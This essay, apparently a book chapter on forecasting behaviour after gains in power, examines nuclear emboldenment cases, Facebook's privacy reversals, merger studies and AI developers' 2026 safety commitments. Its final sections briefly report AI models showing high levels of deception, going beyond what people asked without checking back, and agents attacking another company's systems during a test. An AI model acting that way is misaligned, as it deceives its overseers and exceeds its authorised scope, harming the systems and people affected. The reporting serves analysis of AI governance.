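People who worry about new nuclear states usually ask whether the bomb "emboldens" them. Bell thinks this word covers several kinds of behaviour, and distinguishes six.

| Effect | Definition | One sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Pursuing existing aims more belligerently | More demanding threats in an old dispute |
| Expansion | Taking on wider aims | Alliances or quarrels with new countries |
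| Independence | Acting without an ally's support or against its wishes | Leaving an alliance |
| Bolstering | Strengthening an existing ally or alliance | Stationing forces on an ally's territory |
| Steadfastness | Backing down less and defending the status quo more readily | Answering more military provocations |
| Compromise | Accepting less in an existing dispute | Settling a border by negotiation |

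A state can show several of these behaviours at once and treat different countries differently. The bomb might cause them by changing what the state can do, the penalties it faces or what it wants. Rivals have more to fear from a fight that could turn nuclear. The state depends less on its allies' protection and may need fewer soldiers. Its leaders may also decide that their country deserves a larger role in the world, and the officials who argued for the bomb will want to show that it was worth having.

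An older theory, the *nuclear revolution*, predicts that nuclear weapons make states less competitive. It holds that states compete mainly because they fear attack, so a state that nobody dares to invade can safely compromise and has little reason to expand. Bell found few if any clear cases of compromise. The best candidate is the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe, which came forty years after the first Soviet test and had many other causes. This is fairly good evidence that security alone doesn't make states less ambitious.

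### Britain around 1955

Bell's most detailed study, *Beyond Emboldenment* (2014), compares how Britain handled seven challenges in the Middle East, three before it could deliver a nuclear bomb to the Soviet Union and four after. Britain depended on the United States for its security, and the two countries often disagreed about the region.

| Challenge | American position | What Britain did |
|---|---|---|
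| Iran takes over a British oil company, 1951 | Opposed force | Dropped a plan to seize the refinery |
| Egypt demands that British troops leave, to 1954 | Gave little support | Sought American help, then agreed to go |
| Saudi forces occupy the Buraimi oasis, 1952–54 | Favoured negotiation | Agreed to arbitration |
| Arbitration over Buraimi breaks down, 1955 | Favoured more arbitration | Expelled the Saudis without telling Washington |
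| Egypt takes over the Suez Canal, 1956 | Opposed force | Attacked, together with France and Israel |
| Revolt in Oman, 1957 | Unenthusiastic, but did not oppose force | Sent forces without consulting Washington |
| Coup in Iraq alarms Jordan, 1958 | Did not oppose force, but declined to join | Sent forces |

In Iran in 1951 and at Suez in 1956, a nationalist government took over an asset that British leaders considered vital to their economy, and the United States opposed an attack. British forces could have moved on the Iranian refinery within twelve hours of an order, but the Cabinet concluded that Britain couldn't risk a break with the United States over it. In 1956 Britain attacked Egypt despite American opposition.

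Britain also used the bomb to replace soldiers. Its armed forces stayed at about 850,000 people from 1952 to 1954, then fell to 700,000 by 1957 and to nearly 500,000 by the end of the decade. It kept its overseas commitments, and offered nuclear strikes as its main contribution to the Baghdad Pact, a Middle Eastern alliance it joined in 1955. Bell concludes that Britain became more independent and steadfast and bolstered its allies, but did not become more aggressive, expand its aims or compromise more.

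If the seven responses were in random order, the chance that all three cases of deference came first would be 1 in 35. But other changes in 1955 could also explain the split. For example, Anthony Eden replaced Winston Churchill as prime minister that April. Bell doubts that this mattered much, because Eden had already been running foreign policy and the two men had similar outlooks.

A more serious difficulty is that Britain's need for American help had declined for reasons unrelated to the bomb. In 1953 officials told Eden that Britain had held back from expelling the Saudis from Buraimi because it needed American support in Egypt and Iran. By late 1955, a coup had removed Iran's prime minister and Britain had signed an agreement with Egypt, so that reason for caution had largely gone. The interventions of 1957 and 1958 are also weak evidence of independence, since the United States did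 not actively oppose them.

Some historians have concluded that the bomb was irrelevant to Suez, because nobody in the British government seems to have considered using nuclear weapons against Egypt. Bell argues that it had an indirect effect, making Britain less dependent on American protection and less willing to retreat from the region. British leaders had wanted the bomb partly for independence. Clement Attlee, prime minister when the programme began, said Britain couldn't let itself be wholly in American hands.

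In *The Effects of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons* (2016), a published exchange with Bell, the political scientist Michael Cohen objects that several of the six behaviours are very hard to tell apart from aggression. He also thinks the British evidence does show aggression, though it was brief and had limited aims. Bell's book keeps the distinction, describing Britain as answering challenges more forcefully without seeking territory or resources beyond what it had held before.

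Cohen's argument about Suez seems stronger. Eden wanted to remove Egypt's president, Nasser, as well as recover the canal, which is hard to call a defence of the status quo. Buraimi fits Bell's description better, because Britain restored an earlier boundary and stopped there. For a forecaster, the label matters less than Britain's use of force in a situation where it had recently held back.

If the bomb did cause this, the British case supports the second view. Britain wanted much the same things in 1956 as in 1951, but defying the United States seemed less dangerous. A forecaster who relied on Britain's earlier deference would have been wrong about Suez. But British leaders also overestimated their freedom to act. American financial pressure, including large sales of sterling, helped force them to abandon the operation, and nuclear weapons were no defence against it. A forecaster working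 from power and interests would have had to estimate how free British leaders thought they were, rather than how free they actually were.

### Who becomes aggressive

In his later work, Bell tries to predict which effects each state will show. His theory of *nuclear opportunism* holds that states use the bomb to pursue aims they already have, and that their circumstances determine which aims come first. It asks three questions:

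1. Does the state face a serious threat to its territory, or is it at war? If so, expect aggression and steadfastness towards that enemy, and go no further.
2. If not, does it have a stronger ally that protects it? If so, expect independence from that ally.
3. With or without such an ally, is its relative power rising? If so, expect expansion, bolstering and steadfastness. If not, expect bolstering and steadfastness only.

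Anyone can answer these questions before the state acquires nuclear weapons, so the theory can forecast how the state will behave afterward. *Past and Future Proliferators* and *Nuclear Revolution or Nuclear Revolutions?*, the last two chapters of Bell's book, report how accurate those forecasts were.

| State | Main prediction | Bell's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Aggression | Largely correct |
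| Pakistan | Aggression | Correct |
| Israel | Aggression | Less successful |
| Britain | Independence and bolstering | Correct |
| France | Independence | Correct |
| India | Expansion | Correct, but the bomb may not be the cause |
| United States after 1945 | Expansion and bolstering | Broadly correct, but hard to test |
| China | Expansion and bolstering | Largely wrong |

This is a respectable record for three yes-or-no questions, but it somewhat overstates the support for the theory. Bell had worked out the British results before he published the theory, so Britain is not an independent test. The table also leaves out steadfastness because the theory predicts it for every state. The theory of the nuclear revolution predicts it too, so observing it does little to favor either theory. Bell did not test the theory on the Soviet Union, because its conduct before it had the bomb provides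 no clear baseline, or on North Korea, because it might have acquired the relevant capability at any time from 1993 to 2017.

South Africa had a nuclear device by 1979, while it was fighting in Angola. Its leaders feared that a larger war would bring in Soviet forces. If the war went badly, they planned to threaten a nuclear test, hoping this would make the United States intervene on their behalf. They therefore needed only a device they could test. According to Bell, they then approved operations in Angola that they had previously thought too risky.

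This again fits the second view, since the government's aims stayed the same while the expected penalty fell. The bomb may have made the government bolder, but South Africa had invaded Angola and sent troops far towards the capital in 1975, before it had any device. It also changed leaders in 1978, when P. W. Botha, the hardline defence minister, became prime minister.

People who worry that nuclear weapons embolden states cite Pakistan most often. In 1999, a year after its nuclear tests, Pakistan's army seized territory in the Kargil area of Indian-controlled Kashmir. India fought to retake it but was careful not to cross the line dividing Kashmir. When an adviser said that a second front might be necessary, India's prime minister reportedly objected that Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. Pakistan's forces eventually returned to their original positions.

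Pakistan had tried something similar in 1965, without nuclear weapons, and India had responded by invading Pakistan itself. India's response is therefore the clearest difference between the two years. Pakistan's record showed its wish to take Kashmir by force long before it had the bomb, and a forecaster who used that record would have expected more attempts. This favours the third view. It also favours the second, because attempts had become less dangerous. It gives the fourth view little support, since Pakistan had not been restrained while it was weak.

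Pakistan's army controlled the nuclear programme and planned the Kargil operation, so it had a particular interest in showing that the weapons were useful. Militants with Pakistani backing later attacked India's parliament in 2001, Mumbai in 2008 and Indian forces in Kashmir in 2019. Bell sees this as aggression protected by Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

How much Pakistan's conduct appears to have changed after it acquired nuclear weapons depends on the date chosen for the acquisition. Pakistan was already supporting insurgents in Kashmir by 1990, so the change looks smaller if measured from the 1998 tests than from the late 1980s. But a revolt that broke out in Kashmir in 1989, partly over a disputed local election, had also given Pakistan a new opportunity to intervene. India has since become less cautious. It bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019 and struck many more, including air bases,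 in May 2025.

India became much more active abroad in the 1990s. It joined UN peacekeeping missions in six African and Asian countries after decades of sending almost no troops, and built ties with South-East Asia and Israel. Bell's theory predicts this change, but the Cold War was ending at the same time, and he accepts that the bomb was not obviously the cause.

The bomb had a limited effect on Chinese policy, which makes China the theory's most instructive failure. The theory predicted that China would expand its aims, because it was rising and had no ally to protect it. Bell attributes the limited effect to the distinctive ideas that Mao Zedong and other leaders had about nuclear weapons. This supports the third view, because a forecaster who relied on China's power and circumstances would have been wrong, and knowing what its leaders believed would have helped.

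### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It used two to end its war with Japan. It did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, although it could expect its own position to weaken once the Soviet Union had them.

One explanation is that an attack would probably have failed. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, and it had sent most of its soldiers home. The Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. On the second view, the low chance of success and very high likely losses were enough to hold American leaders back, whether or not they had moral scruples.

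Another explanation is that American leaders thought they had time. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953, but it tested one in 1949. Leaders also hoped that economic aid and new alliances would contain the Soviet Union without a war.

A third explanation is that American leaders, or the voters they answered to, thought it wrong to start such a war. In the earlier model, this would be a large *k*, meaning strong inner reluctance. NSC 68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, gave both moral and practical reasons against a preventive attack. It argued that most Americans would find one unacceptable, and that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender.

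Later events help a little in choosing between these explanations. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs and a large lead, and it still did not attack, so a shortage of bombs can't be the whole reason. But by then the Soviet Union could have used nuclear weapons against America's allies, so although an attack was more likely to succeed, the likely losses were also greater. The restraint fits both the second and third explanations, and nobody can say how much of it each accounts for.

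This case is weaker evidence than is often assumed that even overwhelming power need not lead to conquest. The fourth view concerns actors that can attack and get away with it. The United States couldn't be confident of that in 1948, so we can infer little from its restraint about what it would have done with a decisive advantage.

Its conduct changed greatly in other ways. Before the war, the United States had avoided permanent alliances and tried to stay out of European conflicts. By 1949 it had joined a military alliance with ten Western European countries and Canada, and it later kept troops and bases around the world. Bell argues that the bomb let the United States promise to defend distant allies without the expense of a huge army. The war had also ruined the other great powers and left the Soviet Union in control of half of Europe, so the bomb was probably not the main cause. Whatever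 the cause, a forecaster who treated avoiding alliances as part of America's character would have been badly wrong, which counts against a simple version of the third view.

### What American intelligence expected in 1963

In June 1963, American intelligence agencies tried to forecast how new nuclear states would behave. Their estimate, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, covers China, Israel and France in some detail.

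The analysts did not expect a bomb to make China turn to open military aggression or take significantly greater military risks. They thought its leaders would see that a few weapons had not changed the real balance of power and could not drive the United States out of Asia. But the analysts expected China to feel much stronger, and thought that its policy would probably become more assertive and that it would give more indirect support to revolutionary wars. The State Department's acting intelligence chief objected in a footnote. He thought there was too little evidence that China would see the United States as more reluctant to intervene, and that this claim was "somewhat inconsistent" with what came before it.

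The more cautious half of the forecast did well. After testing its first bomb in 1964, China fought Soviet troops on their shared border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. But before it had nuclear weapons, it had already fought the United States in Korea and fought India in the Himalayas, so its willingness to take military risks does not seem to have risen much. The analysts had reasoned mainly from China's power and interests, so their success supports the second view, though a forecaster who used China's record would have reached a similar answer.

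The forecast for France was also good. The analysts thought France wanted the bomb for prestige and to lead a Europe less dependent on the United States, and that the weapons would encourage the independent policies it already favoured. France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966 and sought better relations with the Soviet Union. Bell counts France's recognition of China as another result of the bomb, but that came in January 1964, several months before France's nuclear bombers entered service, so it may show only that France was already acting independently. The French case supports the first and third views at least as much as the second, because France's earlier conduct had already made its direction clear.

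The analysts did worse on Israel. They expected it to use a nuclear advantage to intimidate its Arab neighbours, who would become more reluctant to provoke it. Most historians think Israel had usable weapons by 1967, though it has never openly admitted to having them. Egypt and Syria attacked it in 1973 to retake land it had occupied six years earlier. Israel's nuclear weapons may have limited their aims, but both countries were also too weak to attempt much more.

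The analysts wrote that the bomb might lead some new nuclear states to pursue their aims more vigorously and cause more local crises. They did not expect it to make most of the likely candidates more aggressive, and they thought it would make those states' enemies more careful. Pakistan was not on their list of candidates, but Kargil fits this forecast well, including India's caution. However, almost any mixture of outcomes would fit it, and the analysts gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the forecasts properly. They did expect different states to respond differently, and events have supported this.

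### Averages across many states

Case studies can show how nuclear weapons might have changed a state's conduct, but a researcher can usually find some change in any country over five years. Statistical studies compare many states.

*Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (Suh, 2022), the newest of these studies, suggests that the average effect is small. It reanalyses data on militarised disputes, meaning those involving at least a threat of force. Nuclear states were no more likely than others to start such disputes. They were less likely to be involved in one at all, whether or not the opponent had nuclear weapons. Suh suggests that a threat to use nuclear weapons is more believable from a state defending its own territory than from one trying to take someone else's.

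Suh also notes that an alarming act by a nuclear state may belong to an older pattern. North Korea tends to stage military provocations around American elections, but it was already doing so before it had the bomb. A forecaster who kept using its earlier record, as the first view recommends, would have done reasonably well on this point.

The statistical evidence is mixed. Bell cites research that found that nuclear states were more likely to start disputes with countries they had never fought before, which would be a sign of expansion. Both results can be true if the new disputes replace old ones.

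An average change near zero can also hide large changes in individual states. Suppose ten states get the bomb, and each had been starting one dispute a year. Two of them double their rate and the other eight cut theirs by a quarter. The total is still ten disputes a year, so a statistical study would find no average effect, though every state's conduct had changed. On the first view, a forecaster should respond by widening the range of the forecast, as with the four firms in the earlier example. Bell's theory is meant to improve on this by predicting which two states will become more aggressive.

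Conduct may change again later. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that nuclear states and their opponents behave differently in disputes as the nuclear state gains experience with its weapons. The 1963 analysts had guessed that the psychological effect of becoming a nuclear power would fade. Bell expects the effects to last longer, because secrecy and entrenched bureaucracies make governments slow to rethink what their weapons are for. If Horowitz is right, a new nuclear state's first few years are a poor guide to its later conduct.

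### States that want the bomb are not typical

Building nuclear weapons takes years and a great deal of money, so a government is more likely to do it if it already expects a serious conflict. Nuclear states may therefore fight more than others even if the bomb doesn't change how they behave.

Suppose a state with dangerous rivals starts a dispute in 30% of years and a state without them does so in 5%, whether or not it has nuclear weapons. If 80% of nuclear states and 10% of other states have dangerous rivals, nuclear states will start disputes in 25% of years on average and the others in 7.5%. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that the bomb more than triples how often a state starts disputes.

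Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo tried to correct for this in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (2009) by modelling which states were likely to build the bomb, then estimating how much difference the bomb itself made. They found that it raised a state's diplomatic standing but did not much affect whether the state fought. This supports the second view's point that a stronger state may get more without fighting. However, the correction depends on how accurately they modelled which states build the bomb, and they had few cases from which to estimate that.

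Comparing a state's conduct before and after it gets the bomb avoids part of the problem, because its rivals usually stay the same. But it can create an error in the opposite direction. If governments hurry to finish a bomb when a conflict is at its worst, tension will often ease afterwards anyway, and the bomb will seem to be the reason. Rivals may also strengthen their armies before the weapons are ready, which would hide some of the bomb's effect.

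Bell instead infers from the same facts that nuclear weapons should change the conduct of the states that acquire them more than they would change a typical state's, because those states are probably the ones that expect to gain most from them. He accepts that the circumstances that make a state want the bomb may also make it want to be more aggressive, but he thinks the weapons still matter because they let the state do what it already wanted to. This selection is not much of a problem when forecasting the next nuclear state, which will probably have chosen the bomb for similar reasons. It matters more when forecasting an actor that becomes powerful by luck or because its rivals collapse, since that actor may have no plans for using its new power.

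Iraq is one of the missing cases mentioned under the first view, because other countries stopped it before it had a bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq's nuclear programme ended after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Captured records suggest that Saddam Hussein at least considered using nuclear weapons as cover for a conventional attack on Israel. If Iraq had built a bomb, it might have been one of the clearest examples of aggression after a gain in power.

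## Do gains in power change conduct? Facebook and the AI developers

Young companies often publish promises about how they will behave, because they are trying to win customers. States seldom do this. A government building a bomb, for example, doesn't publish a list of the uses it rules out. Once a company is ahead, forecasters can compare its conduct with what it promised.

### Facebook's privacy promises

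*The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) argues that Facebook won its market by promising privacy and dropped the promise once its users had nowhere else to go. The article is a legal case against the company, written by a former digital advertising executive, so it isn't a neutral history. But the main steps it describes were public and are easy to date.

In 2007 Facebook was one of hundreds of social networks, competing with MySpace and services run by Google and Yahoo, among others. It set itself apart by offering more privacy, including a promise not to track what its users did elsewhere online.

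Facebook first tried to go back on that promise in November 2007, when it launched Beacon, a system that showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends. Users objected, Facebook apologised within weeks, and it closed Beacon in 2009. It tried again in 2010, the year it began supplying "Like" buttons to other websites. In Srinivasan's account, both attempts failed because users still had enough alternatives.

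Facebook went public in May 2012 and passed a billion users that October. MySpace had already collapsed, and Google closed Orkut, its own early social network, in 2014. In June 2014 Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other websites to choose which ads to show them. This time it did not withdraw the plan. By 2018 nearly three million websites carried the Like button.

In 2011, a forecaster who looked at what Facebook had attempted would have worried more than one who looked only at outcomes, because the company had backed down whenever its users complained. In the earlier example of the restrained actor and the opportunist, two violations in twenty chances raise the forecast of a violation, once the actor is free, to 56%, compared with 20% after a clean record. Laplace's rule, applied to the same two violations, gives only 14%.

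Facebook's history therefore fits the third view, because the company had revealed what it wanted while it was still weak. It fits the second view equally well. Advertising supplied more than 98% of Facebook's revenue in 2017, and the price of an advertisement depended on how much the company knew about its viewers. Facebook had always stood to gain from tracking users, but had held back because they might leave.

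The share sale gave Facebook new owners who wanted revenue to grow, a billion users made its data more valuable, and the loss of rivals reduced the penalty for breaking a promise. Because its aims, its means and the penalties it faced may all have changed within about two years, this one case can't show how much each change contributed.

### Whether this was unusual

In Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that Facebook broke antitrust law. Firms raise prices once they no longer have competitors, and Gans expects them to lower quality, including privacy, in the same way. As an early user, he had not read Facebook's statements as promises. If they were, he thinks consumer-protection and contract law are better ways to enforce them than antitrust law. He also worries about holding young firms to everything they say, because their circumstances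 change and they need room to experiment.

This is a reasonable objection to Srinivasan's legal argument, but it makes Facebook's conduct easier to forecast. If companies normally impose worse terms when they lose rivals, someone who knew only that Facebook's rivals were disappearing had good reason to expect worse terms. Gans also describes a commercial version of the commitment problem. Sophisticated customers will worry that a new network will change its behaviour once it dominates, so a network that can make a believable promise has an advantage. However, customers have little power to enforce the promise later.

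The government had some power to enforce it. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and antitrust, accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy, and the company accepted an order restricting its conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. Legal penalties had partly replaced commercial ones, but they did not prevent the 2014 change.

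The FTC filed an antitrust suit against Facebook in December 2020, mainly over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, by then called Meta. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, regardless of its earlier position, and that the agency had failed to do so because TikTok and YouTube now competed with Meta. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

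The ruling suggests that a forecaster should be careful about declaring a constraint gone for good. TikTok did not exist when Facebook announced in 2014 that it would use people's browsing for advertisements, but by 2025 a court considered it a serious competitor. The ruling doesn't settle whether Facebook had enough rivals in 2014 to make it keep its word.

### A base rate from mergers

A forecaster can't get a base rate from one company. Studies of mergers are the nearest substitute, because a merger removes a competitor on a known date, so researchers can compare prices before and after. Orley Ashenfelter, Daniel Hosken and Matthew Weinberg reviewed 49 such studies in *Did Robert Bork Understate the Competitive Impact of Mergers?* (2014), and 36 of them found that prices had risen. At face value, that gives a 73% chance that a firm will raise prices after it absorbs a rival.

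The figure is probably too high for a typical merger, because researchers tend to study mergers that looked worrying. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and David Stillerman reduced this problem in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (2023) by examining a comprehensive set of mergers among makers of American packaged consumer goods. Prices rose by 1.5% on average, but the effects varied a lot between mergers.

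An average this small can still be useful if there are enough cases. By the rule under the first view, a forecaster with a hundred past mergers should add the 1.5 points to her central forecast unless the standard deviation between mergers is above 15 points. She couldn't justify adding even the average change she had seen in the earlier example, which had only four dominant firms.

These studies probably understate the effect of a gain like Facebook's. Regulators try to block the mergers they expect to be most harmful, so most that go ahead bring only modest gains in market power. Raising a price also differs from breaking a promise, because a firm that has never promised low prices doesn't risk its reputation for honesty by charging more. The merger results are good evidence of the direction in which a firm's conduct will move when it loses a competitor, but not of how far it will move.

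### When competition punishes caution

Even the direction of the effect may not hold for companies that develop AI. Facebook's rivals gave it a reason to protect privacy, but competition among AI developers often works against safety promises. Testing and security take time, so a rival that does less of both can release its model first.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that leading American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A developer twelve weeks ahead of its nearest rival could delay a model by six weeks to make it safer and still be six weeks ahead. With a four-week lead, the same delay would leave it two weeks behind. A larger lead therefore makes a safety promise easier to keep, although Facebook's lead had the opposite effect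 on its privacy promise.

To predict what an actor will do when a constraint loosens, a forecaster therefore first has to identify what the actor had been doing because of that constraint. The AI developers are also a less clear test than Facebook. They have become far more capable and influential since 2023 but still have close rivals, so only some of the conditions behind their earlier conduct have changed.

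### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights could use them to run the model.

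Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and leaks and press reports did not count.

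The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Scores were worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The low score for security is less alarming than it looks. Wang and colleagues point out that a zero means only that they didn't find sufficient public evidence. Companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they were keeping their other commitments. A company may also have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

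A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when companies that keep the promise usually publish the evidence. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that a company is keeping its security promise. Companies that keep it publish adequate evidence 30% of the time, and companies that break it never do. A zero then lowers the chance only to 41%. A zero is much more informative for a promise to publish a report. If researchers would find a compliant company's report 95% of the time, a zero lowers the chance of compliance from 50% to about 5%.

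A high score is limited evidence too. Some indicators are vague, such as whether a company "advances" AI safety research, and a company can satisfy them with work it would have done anyway. The study has no measurements from before the commitments, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. It also scored companies only once, at the end of 2024, so it can't show whether they became more or less faithful to their commitments as they grew more powerful.

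The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group made up of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%. They are also among the most powerful companies on the list, so their scores are slight evidence that power alone doesn't make companies careless about their promises. The evidence is only slight because large companies have more staff to write documents and early signatories had longer to comply.

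Later evidence, on changes over time, was less favourable. In July 2026 NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that a third-party review had found the leading AI companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols. Weakening a written rule gives a company more freedom to do something dangerous and leaves outsiders with less to hold it to, though the company may not have done anything dangerous yet.

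### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had made a prominent change of this kind on 24 February 2026, when it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version no longer committed Anthropic to do this regardless of what its competitors did. It also separated the steps the company would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public reports on risk.

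Anthropic explained that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and that one developer could not implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that the world would be no safer if careful developers stopped while others went ahead. But Time reported that the new version still provided for a delay if the company's leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

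In the same week that it relaxed one commitment, Anthropic kept another under heavy pressure. It refused a US Defense Department demand to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and military contractors.

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was worried about the model's ability to hack. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, lists this decision among several episodes that made the company important to national security. In June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general release, with added safeguards.

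That month Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the measures Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly campaigned for, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, were "not enough". By September he wanted developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems during a test. He committed Anthropic to one step immediately, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. By the end of November, the company had begun working with them.

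On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what people had asked without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision applied only to that model, and OpenAI did not announce a general pause.

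Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November, in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Some news reports conflated two separate steps. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It also delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January for its next frontier model. Lotz lists the paused launches separately from this delay.

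The training delay lasts at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He wanted the time to better secure the company's model weights and improve its *alignment* work, which aims to make models act as people intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security.

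Neither step withdrew anything that customers already had. The training delay left Anthropic's current models available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company's smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop later ones, while Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

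### What the record would have predicted

In August 2026 a forecaster could have compiled a discouraging record of weakened safety pledges at the leading AI companies. Suppose she had counted five changes, all of which loosened the rules (the number is invented). Laplace's rule would have given a one-in-seven chance, or 14%, that a company's next move would be towards more caution. If she had treated OpenAI and Anthropic as independent, she would have put the chance of both making such a move at 2%.

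Both did so within about ten weeks. Part of her mistake was assuming that the two companies' decisions were independent. The companies compete, hire from the same pool of researchers and watch the same incidents, so something that makes one of them more cautious will often affect the other. If they always changed in the same way, the chance of both becoming more cautious would have been 14%, seven times as high.

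She had also used the wrong reference class. A company that loosens a written pledge can then act either carefully or recklessly. She was asking what companies would do with particular models that worried them, and the best precedent for that was Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview. A forecaster who started from that case would have expected companies to withhold a model occasionally and release it once they were satisfied with its safeguards. One case can't support a precise probability, but this one pointed in the right direction.

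The terms of the February policy were an even better guide to Anthropic's conduct. Under those terms, Anthropic would not stop alone while others overtook it, but might delay if it was ahead and the danger was serious. The November delay is close to what those terms imply. A count of weakened pledges would miss this, because it would include the policy only as one more weakening. The policy works like the model described under the first view, with a term that takes effect when conditions change.

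Her gloomy record would still have helped in judging the size of the change. Six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants the law to require. Neither company bound itself to anything as strong as the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. A prediction that developers would avoid costly, binding restrictions on themselves would have been mostly right.

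### Why the companies held back

To predict what the companies will do next, a forecaster needs to know why they became more cautious. The most straightforward explanation is new evidence of danger. OpenAI withdrew its model after finding specific faults in it. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, and that the events of the summer changed his mind about how much caution was enough.

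That can't be the whole explanation for Anthropic, because it had withheld a model in April and its chief executive was calling for stronger policies in June. Amodei also said that no particular incident had prompted the November delay. The evidence may have persuaded him to do more of something he already favoured.

A second explanation is that the companies' leaders hold sincere beliefs about safety and act on them when they can. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The dispute with the Defense Department best supports this explanation, because the company kept its restrictions when dropping them would have been much easier. The February revision seems to be evidence against it, though perhaps only weak evidence. Someone who sincerely believes that careful developers reduce the danger by staying at the front would refuse to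 stop alone, but would still slow down when the company could do so without falling behind.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more sceptical in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. If so, observers who count its good decisions will attribute some of them to its character when it had little choice.

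Pressure from governments might be one of those circumstances. By late November, calls for restrictions on AI were growing, and Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. The White House had already backed a voluntary accord that recommended steps similar to embedding evaluators. A company that expects strict laws may try to show that it can regulate itself.

But Amodei was asking for laws stricter than his own company's practice, including a power for government agencies to block training, which would be an unlikely way to fend off regulation. He may want the laws themselves. They would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic could be careful without falling behind. In February, the government had demanded fewer restrictions, and the company did not give way. Government pressure is therefore a weak explanation for Anthropic's conduct over the whole year, though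 it may have affected the timing in the autumn.

Commercial interest is harder to rule out. Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the announcement, and Nolan reports that they rose about 7% when the market opened after it. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, but it doesn't show that they rewarded the delay, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption circulated over the same weekend.

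The company also had critics to satisfy. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Losing such people's trust could make recruiting harder. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell this to the companies they turned down. Competitors then become more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and it works because caution can be good for business.

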